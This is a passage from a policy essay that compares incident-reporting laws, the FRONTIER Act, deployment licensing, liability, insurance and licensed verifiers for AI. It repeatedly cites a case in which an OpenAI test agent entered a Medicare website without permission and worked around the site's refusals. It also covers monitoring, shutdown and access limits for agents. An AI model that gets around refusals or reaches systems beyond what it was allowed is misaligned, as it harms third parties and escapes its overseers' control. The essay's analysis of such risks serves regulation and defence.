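Legislators have set different deadlines for developers to report incidents. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed limits, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns its model was involved.

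Suppose that all three had covered the Medicare intrusion and that OpenAI learned of it on 12 August.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest report | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law | 15 days | 27 August | In force, but nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful, given an unreleased model and minor harm |

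Each deadline would have led to a report well before 10 September. If the 72-hour limit had applied, and Services Australia had been told at once and reacted as quickly as it later did, the website would have gone offline around 20 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did.

The event that starts the deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. A company that is still gathering facts can argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident. Kwon gave roughly this explanation for the delay. Under New York's wording, the 72 hours begin before the company has all the facts.

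Better monitoring might have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, but none of these deadlines would have. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use, and that it had reported a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Searching old records is slower and expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of them.

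These laws also require the developers they cover to report to state or EU officials, not to the organisation whose system the agent entered. An official in California could have known about the intrusion in August while the Medicare website stayed open. Developers of agents should be required to warn the affected organisation directly, through a channel that someone reads. Services Australia checked its inbox once a day, and nine days passed before Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the email.

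### Illinois's audits and the White House accord

Incident reports rely on a company's account of itself, as do the safety plans that California makes large developers publish. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds audits by outside firms, which check whether a large developer is following its own plan. Such an auditor might have caught a mistake like Knight Capital's inaccurate certificate. But these audits do not assess whether the plan itself is adequate. If a plan did not mention agents that reach live websites during tests, the developer could follow it and still have another incident like the Medicare one.

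On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord on the most advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Companies can start on these measures without waiting for Congress, and the accord applies across state lines. But it is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no law, and other developers have not signed it. North America's grid standards were also voluntary before the 2003 blackout.

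### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for binding federal rules is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later retraining. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would reach that total in about four months.

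The duties increase with the developer's size. Each level adds to the one above it in the table.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any above the threshold | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan, register and have a yearly independent audit |
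| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as California does, but its list of critical safety incidents is broader. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. The Medicare intrusion would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define loss of control. The report would have been due on 15 August, and the penalty is up to $1 million a day, so a developer that did not report until 10 September could have owed up to $26 million. The report would still have gone to the US Commerce Department, not to Australia.

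The verifier has a harder job than the yearly auditor because it must judge whether the plan is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test sets no numerical threshold, and two competent verifiers could disagree widely about the benefits. The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, but the Commerce Department could withdraw a verifier's licence for approving inadequate safeguards. This makes the arrangement more independent than letting Boeing's employees approve documents for the FAA.

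The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, or restrict particular uses of it, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on new findings. The power resembles California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving, but it would not have applied to the Medicare agent, which fell far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe.

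Officials are allowed to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is a weakness. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build equally capable models with fewer calculations, and those models would fall outside the act.

### What the bill leaves to the states

The July text bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A savings clause, which lists what a federal law leaves alone, protects state rules on deployers and users as long as those rules place no obligations on developers about how they build, test or release models. It also protects general laws, children's safety rules and rules on what state governments buy.

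Under this text, Colorado could still require an employer to explain why an AI hiring agent rejected an applicant, but Illinois could not require the developer of the agent's underlying model to undergo an audit for catastrophic risk.

The duties that would replace state law fall only on developers above the computing threshold, but the preemption clause protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model. Federal law might therefore stop a state from requiring the developer of a small dosing model to report safety incidents, without imposing a similar requirement itself. A hospital that trained its own model would also count as a developer, so courts would have to decide which of its duties came from its role as a deployer.

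On 19 November Trahan's office proposed to leave stronger state laws in force, but it had not released the full text by the end of that month (Broadband Breakfast). The federal 72-hour deadline would match New York's and would presumably replace California's longer 15-day deadline.

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith). The three-year limit appeared in the broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The preemption clause in the July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

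### The argument for regulating models

A fault in a general-purpose model is carried into every product that contains the model. Suppose 5,000 companies build agents on a model that tends to look for another way in when a website refuses it access. If each company spends $20,000 on finding and controlling this tendency, they will spend $100 million in total, and the least careful will do it badly. The developer could correct the fault once for all of them. Only the developer can retrain the model or search billions of past runs for similar behaviour.

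Lists of risky uses are a poor guide to what an agent may do. Looking up figures on health spending is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act or a consequential decision under Colorado's law, and few legislators would think of adding it. The danger at Medicare arose from the steps the agent took to find an answer, before OpenAI had sold the model to anyone. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so a regulator could watch all of those companies closely, but it could never watch every business that uses an agent that closely.

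Critics of this approach reply that no one can declare a model safe for every purpose. Testing a website for weaknesses is a crime without the owner's permission, and a developer often cannot tell which customers have it. A model that refused all such work would be less useful to banks, which the European Central Bank wants to find and repair weaknesses faster. Inspecting the model also would not reveal that a hospital had entered a wrong figure in its drug table. Small models matter too, since a scan-reading program may need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ calculations and still miss tumours in thousands of patients.

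### The argument for regulating uses

The same wrong answer may be harmless in a draft advertisement and fatal in a dosing program. A regulator that sets rules according to how AI is used can be strict with the dosing program and leave the advertisement alone, so companies do not pay for precautions that protect nobody. It can also use what it already knows about its industry. The FDA, for example, knows how quickly a missed collapsed lung can kill, while a general AI regulator would have to learn this.

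Some controls on how AI is used, such as a broker's order limits, work regardless of which model an agent runs on. They do not become outdated when a developer releases a more capable model, and they do not depend on how much computation was used to train it.

A broker's check works because every order passes through one point before reaching the exchange. An AI agent with internet access, by contrast, can reach millions of systems, most of which belong to organisations that never agreed to deal with it. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer, so stricter rules for health agencies that deploy AI would not have prevented the intrusion. Separate regulators for health, finance and transport might also each see one odd incident without learning that all three involved the same model.

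Much of the disagreement is about whether controls around a model can make up for dangerous tendencies in it. They often can when the system has one task and a few fixed connections, as a program that reads X-rays does. But a deployer has to anticipate far more when an agent chooses its own steps.

### Combining the two

Suppose that agents carry out a million tasks a day and that in one task out of 10,000 the model tries to enter a system without permission. Of these 100 daily attempts, ten would remain if either better training prevented 90% or deployers' controls blocked 90%. With both measures, one attempt a day would succeed, provided that the two fail independently.

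Better training and a deployer's controls may not fail independently. The attempts that survive better training could be the most ingenious, and so the most likely to get past the controls too. If ten attempts survived and the controls stopped only half of them, five would succeed. The gain is much smaller than multiplying their failure rates would imply, but there would still be half as many intrusions as with either measure alone.

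Developers should be responsible for behaviour that is harmful in almost any setting, such as entering systems without permission or evading monitoring. This duty should cover tests as well as finished products, and developers should have to tell customers about known weaknesses. Each industry's regulator should decide how many errors are tolerable, which actions need a person's approval and what evidence a deployer must keep. The EU's AI Act already has duties of both kinds, and the FRONTIER Act would divide them between the federal government and the states.

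Two sets of rules cost more than one and let each party blame the other. After an accident, the developer may say that the hospital gave the agent too much access, and the hospital may say that the model should not have misused it. Records of the agent's actions and permissions would help a court decide between them. For a program with a single medical task, adding rules for the underlying model may bring little benefit. The case for both sets of rules is much stronger for agents, because neither the developer nor the deployer can see the whole chain of events.

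### What deployers can control

A deployer cannot retrain the model, but it can decide what the agent can reach. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to reorder medicines can give the agent its own account, let it read stock levels but not patient records, and connect it to only five approved suppliers. Even if the model then looked for data elsewhere, it would have few ways to reach it. Access is harder to restrict for a research agent, which needs much of the public internet to be useful.

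Spending limits need to cover totals as well as single payments. Suppose an agent may spend up to $2,000 on an order, and a fault makes it place six orders a minute. It could spend $720,000 in an hour without breaking that limit. A daily limit of $10,000 would stop it after five orders, in less than a minute.

The hospital should enforce these limits in its payment and access systems. Instructing the agent not to overspend is much weaker, because the model may misread the instruction or give more weight to finishing the task. The Medicare website also refused the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals.

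The hospital needs to be able to cancel the agent's account and connections without relying on the agent to shut itself down. It also needs to decide in advance who may do this, which Knight Capital had not done, and what happens to unfinished work. Since a shutdown cannot recall orders already sent, it is safer to have a person approve expensive or irreversible actions first. But an employee who has to approve hundreds of routine orders a day will soon stop reading them.

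The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, recommends similar precautions. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before using it, limit its tools and access, name the people accountable for it and require human approval at important points. It also advises them to test the agent, monitor it in service and train its users. Like the Financial Stability Board's advice on agents, the framework is voluntary, so a careless deployer can ignore it unless a law makes the deployer liable for the result.

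Organisations that do not use agents have to prepare for them too. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, and the minister responsible for Services Australia asked the agency to move the Medicare statistics to a newer, better-protected government site (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). This is good advice, since criminals can deliberately use agents to attack websites. But it leaves the owners of old websites to pay for a risk that AI companies have increased, and a small clinic or town council may not have the money or staff to protect its site.

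## Proposals for a general regime and the cost of regulation to useful products

When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare website, no rule for hospitals, banks or employers applied to it. Several proposals would cover all industries: a national system for reporting failures, authorisation that a regulator can revoke, liability with compulsory insurance, and licensed private bodies that verify safety. They would also impose costs on useful products. Economists have measured such costs under earlier rules for medical devices, phone apps and financial services.

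### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

European lawmakers faced the first half of this dilemma with the AI Act. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers later had to add duties for general-purpose models. A hospital faces the second half when it reorganises a department around a program and then discovers a fault in the program.

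Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Software seems to suit this advice, since Waymo can correct thousands of cars with one update. But the organisation around the software is harder to change, because staff lose practice at the old method and other companies build products on the same model.

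### A national system for adverse events

Drug makers have long had to report unexpected harm from their medicines to a central agency. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University, proposes a similar system for AI, because many risks appear only when people use a model in ways its developer did not test. Lawmakers would have to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and how soon, who may read it, and which penalties or protections apply. The researchers would require reports only for severe, narrowly defined events and make the rest voluntary, because a broad or vague duty could discourage companies from reporting or overwhelm the agency with poor data.

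Collecting reports in one place helps most with faults that each user rarely sees. If a dosing program makes a certain error once every five years in each hospital, staff will probably dismiss it as a fluke. Across 1,000 hospitals, the error happens 200 times a year. Even if staff report only one case in 20, the agency will receive ten reports a year, and an analyst who sorts them by product could notice the pattern within months. The same method could reveal a fault in a general-purpose model if reporters must state which model the product contains.

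To determine how often a product fails, the agency would need figures on its use as well as reports of failures. If one program has twenty reports and another has two, the first may be worse, it may have ten times as many users, or its users may be more conscientious about reporting.

Taxpayers would pay for the agency, and companies would pay for their staff's time. Gailmard and colleagues point out that licensing and auditing require large initial investments, which governments may not make. But an agency that relied on reports would still need staff to read them. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had received $4 billion from Amazon alone.

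Companies may also fear that a report will help customers sue them. American aviation offers a partial model, which covers pilots and other staff. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects their confidential reports of near misses, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reported promptly. An equivalent for AI would have to exclude serious harm, or companies could escape responsibility for it by reporting it.

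California's 2025 law on powerful models provides part of such a system by letting both companies and the public report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Because the law is about powerful models, a nurse who caught a wrong dose from a small medical model would need a different channel to report it.

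Reporting eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma because regulators learn of harm sooner, when fewer organisations depend on the product. Reporting does not give regulators power to act. Gailmard and colleagues reply that agencies such as the FDA and NHTSA can already order or oversee recalls but often lack information.

### Authorisation that a regulator can revoke

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a licence for each use of an AI system in a particular setting. A hospital could have permission to use a model for sorting its post but not for setting drug doses. The procedure has five steps:

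1. The applicant describes the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of stopping it and the intended use.
2. The applicant submits evidence, such as test results and monitoring plans, in a digital form that would reveal any later alteration.
3. Standard tests produce scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control, and auditability.
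4. The authority approves the use, approves it with conditions or refuses it. Every score must reach the minimum for that industry and country. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must reach it too.
5. A digital certificate states the permitted use and an expiry date. Insurers and customers can check whether it is still valid, and the authority can suspend it after a serious incident or a change in the model's behaviour.

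If every score had to be at least 80, a dosing program that scored 92, 88, 90, 60 and 95 would fail because of the 60, although its average is 85. A company therefore could not make up for a missing off switch with excellent records.

The scheme is one researcher's design, and its details need work. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems that score above the minimum, so the rule only makes sense if a higher score means lower risk. There is also no agreed way to measure alignment out of 100. Statistical certification could give the risk score a firmer meaning, but only for failure rates that testers can realistically measure. The proposal also overstates the lack of existing regulation, since the FDA already clears scan-reading programs and California issues permits for driverless taxis.

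Applicants would probably pay fees, as device makers do at the FDA. A fixed fee for each deployment would be hardest on small hospitals, and a slow authority could delay useful products in every industry at once.

The power to revoke a certificate eases the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, because users know from the start that permission may end. On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, modelled on the FAA's. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his proposal at length.

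Two days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the weakness was narrow, that competing models carried similar risks and that hundreds of millions of people had access to the product. The shutdown also affected allied governments that used Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

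The Commerce Department relied on export controls because Congress had created no procedure for withdrawing a model on safety grounds. A licensing law could require the regulator to give reasons, limit its order to the dangerous use and hear appeals quickly. Separate certificates for each use would make narrow orders easier. But if the fault lay in the model itself, the regulator might have to suspend thousands of certificates on the same day, and losing all those systems at once would itself be a common-mode failure. A hospital should therefore have to show that it can work without the system before it receives a certificate.

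### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so a regulator does not have to predict that harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company can owe compensation even if it was careful. Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there will be enough money to compensate victims, and gives insurers a reason to inspect the companies they cover.

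In 2025, California barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted on its own, according to the news organisation CalMatters. They can still argue that someone else was partly at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software companies strictly liable for defects. Neither law requires insurance, but California has long required companies that test driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages.

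Liability is weakest against the largest failures because no company can lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and its product has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in cases over smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If the developer's product caused one such accident a year, a court would have to add about $990 million each time to make up the difference. The developer could pay this, but the court would first have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and experts might disagree about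 that by a factor of 100.

Shared software is also hard to insure. Suppose insurers cover the 1,000 hospitals of the earlier example, each with a 1% yearly chance of a dosing error that costs $1 million. A premium of $10,000 per hospital raises $10 million a year, which equals the average loss. If the hospitals use independent programs, claims will vary only moderately from year to year. If they all use the same program, insurers will pay nothing in most years, but a single failure will cost them $1 billion, ten times what they collect in a decade. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims related to AI.

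The American nuclear industry handles the same problem with a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant operator buys as much insurance as the market offers. If the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, although careful developers would help pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

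Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines how liability can affect the supply of a shared component. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer to the bankrupt manufacturer. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that after this change, patenting for implants fell substantially relative to patenting for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected such suppliers from most claims.

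A provider of general-purpose models might likewise forbid medical uses if one hospital's claim could exceed the provider's income from the whole medical industry. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont's material was inert and the implant maker designed the product, whereas a language model may itself output the wrong dose. Still, a law that makes the provider liable for everything built on its model could keep useful products off the market without making the model safer.

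Liability eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma in one respect, since the company chooses its own precautions and usually knows the product best. It helps less with the second half, because a court may take years to decide a case, and by then the product may be widely used in hospitals.

### Licensed verifiers and California's SB 813

Other proposals would let government-licensed private organisations check AI systems. Supporters hope that competing verifiers can improve their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. California's Senate Bill 813, signed on 9 September 2026, is the first American law of this kind, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Lawmakers changed the bill considerably over 18 months.

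| Version | Effect on a lawsuit | Who would set the standards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Near-total immunity for certified products | Private certifiers, under plans accepted by the attorney general |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | A presumption that the developer took due care, which the victim could rebut | Private certifiers, within baseline rules from the attorney general |
| June 2026 | No liability merely for missing a standard | A new state commission of seven members |
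| Signed law | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | No new state standards; an agency sets criteria for verifiers |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains the problem with the first version. A taxi company might notice serious faults in certified driving software and put its cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could sue neither the taxi company nor the developer unless the misconduct was intentional. The company would also have a reason not to look for faults, since knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional.

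The committee also warned of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers attract customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and believed that only a handful of organisations were qualified.

*SB 813* (2026), a page on the bill tracker GovBuddy, reproduces the signed text of the bill. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing bad ones. No company has to hire one. A company that does may pay market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result of the review. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

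Under this payment rule, a verifier that fails a product still gets its fee, but the company can choose a more lenient verifier next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

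California could adopt the same arrangement for AI, with companies paying into a common fund. Repeating a measurement would be harder for AI. A second reading of a chimney's emissions should be close to the first, but two competent verifiers may honestly disagree about a model's risks.

The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) also objects that the law does not require a verifier to have any minimum experience or to prove that its methods work, even though a state designation will impress customers and courts. The industry group expects voluntary audits to become compulsory in practice. If a hospital is sued over a dosing program, for example, its lawyers will want an audit to show the jury, so hospitals may insist on one before they buy. This pressure could be useful if the audits are good, but otherwise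 companies will pay for a document that protects them in court and does little for patients.

Federal lawmakers would go further and require verification of the largest developers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawmakers' June 2026 draft included a liability shield for verifiers. The shield would have removed one reason for verifiers to be careful. Fathom (2026) argues that verifiers will stay honest because they could lose their licence if their work "does not hold up in the field". That threat may work for common faults, but disastrous shared failures are so rare that a careless verifier could look as good as a careful one for a decade or more.

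Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. Licensed verifiers ease the first problem if they find dangers before release. They help with the second only if someone can act on an unfavourable report, and California's law gives verifiers no power to stop a product.

### Approval times for new kinds of device

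A regulator can delay a useful product because the product is dangerous, or because the regulator has not yet decided how to judge it. Ariel Stern separated these causes in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) by using FDA records of high-risk medical devices to compare the first device of each kind with later ones. The first took 7.2 months (34%) longer to gain approval, which implies averages of about 28 months for first devices and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

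The technical novelty of a device explained little of the difference. Approval times fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they struggle more with the extra cost.

The finding about guidelines probably applies well to AI. It suggests that by stating early what evidence it wants, an authority could save companies time without accepting weaker evidence. The EU's missing technical standards have created the same kind of uncertainty. The figure of 7.2 months is less applicable, because Stern studied the FDA's strictest route and nearly all AI-enabled devices use the faster 510(k) route. Many AI products also change several times a year, so a seven-month delay could harm their makers more than it harms the maker of a heart valve. Change control plans reduce this problem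 for updates but not for the first approval.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applied to companies of every size. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied its effect on 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law led about a third of existing apps to leave the store. Launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

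Many of the missing apps would have had few users, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which app will succeed. If one new app in 1,000 becomes widely useful and launches fall from 200,000 to 100,000, the public loses 100 useful apps. The researchers built this uncertainty into an economic model and estimated that the law would reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third each in the long run.

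The law affected the whole store at once, so there was no comparable group of unaffected apps. The conclusion therefore depends on the timing of the change, and the long-run figures also depend on the model's assumptions. The study does not estimate the value of the privacy that people gained, and some of the apps that left may have been misusing data.

These results are a reason for caution about a general regime for AI that applies the same rules to a hobbyist's program as to a hospital's. They are weaker evidence against rules confined to high-risk uses, because a company selling an expensive system to water utilities is less likely to abandon it over a few hours of paperwork than the developer of a free torch app.

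Privacy rules also favoured large suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites reduced their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. If AI rules had a similar effect, they could increase dependence on a few shared models.

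### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision, often with guidance or relief from some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues measured its effect on young financial technology firms. After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital than comparable firms that did not enter, and they became 50% more likely to raise any capital.

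The regulator chose the firms in the sandbox, so they might have attracted investors anyway. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing early entrants with firms that passed the same selection but entered later. They concluded that admission reassured investors and reduced uncertainty about the rules. But the study measured funding, not product safety, and a sandbox could raise funding simply by making a weak product look officially approved.

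The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide access to an AI sandbox. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for what it does there, although it remains liable for harm to others. The British result suggests that sandboxes could help small AI companies raise money. They are less useful for preventing large-scale failures, because they are small by design. A trial of 1,000 uses without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 333. It also cannot show what happens when thousands of customers use the product at once.

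Sandboxes ease Collingridge's dilemma for common faults because the regulator observes real use while the company can still redesign the product. The company also learns which evidence the regulator will want.

### A review of AI compliance in critical sectors

Studies of AI rules themselves are much weaker than these. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) reviews 45 articles on health care, finance, energy and defence. It identifies three problems: fragmented rules, compliance burdens that fall heavily on smaller companies, and governance methods that do not fit the organisations using them. It recommends rules that vary with risk, compliance work from the start of product design, and AI whose results people can explain.

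These conclusions are plausible, but the review does not measure how much any rule costs or how many products it has stopped. Most of the articles are case studies, policy analyses or conceptual papers. The researchers searched in April and May 2025, before most of the EU's duties for AI had begun, so the articles could offer little evidence of those duties' actual effects. They report keeping only sources of high or medium quality. However, their search produced 78 relevant articles, and removing 33 duplicates leaves exactly 45, so the published counts show no article excluded for quality.

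Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma also warn that rigid rules leave "life-saving innovations on the shelf". They cite other publications for this but name no product and give no estimate of lives lost. The review is useful for learning what researchers and officials worry about, but legislators cannot use either it or the technology industry's $600 billion estimate to determine whether a proposed rule costs too much.

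### Trust, demand and accidents

Safety rules might also help useful products by making customers more willing to buy them. A hospital that cannot tell a good scan-reading program from a bad one may buy neither, and a reliable certificate would help the maker of the good one. Supporters of SB 813 made this argument to the California Senate but offered no data.

Public grades can change what people buy even when there is no clear proof that they make people safer. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that customers responded to the grades, hygiene scores improved, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in admissions in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant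 Hygiene Grading* (2019) and could not confirm that the grades caused it. A large salmonella outbreak had raised illness in southern California before the grades began, which made the later fall look like an effect of the policy.

Accidents can also increase demand for safety. In late 2009, the press reported that CT scanners had exposed hundreds of patients to too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) found that patents and new FDA clearances for radiation scanners then rose relative to those for other medical devices, particularly for technology that reduced the dose. Hospitals still needed scanners, so manufacturers competed to offer safer ones. AI developers may respond in the same way where customers can recognise a safer product and have no good substitute for AI.

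An accident can close a market even to companies that had nothing to do with it. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany shut eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months and the last three in 2023. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, so the accident was not the only cause, but it led the government to reverse a recent decision to let the reactors run longer.

Driverless taxis have so far followed a different course. The San Francisco crash of 2023 contributed to the end of Cruise, but Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. California's regulator could treat the two companies differently because it had separate permits and crash records for each. Without separate records, officials who want to act quickly after an accident may have to restrict every company, including the careful ones.
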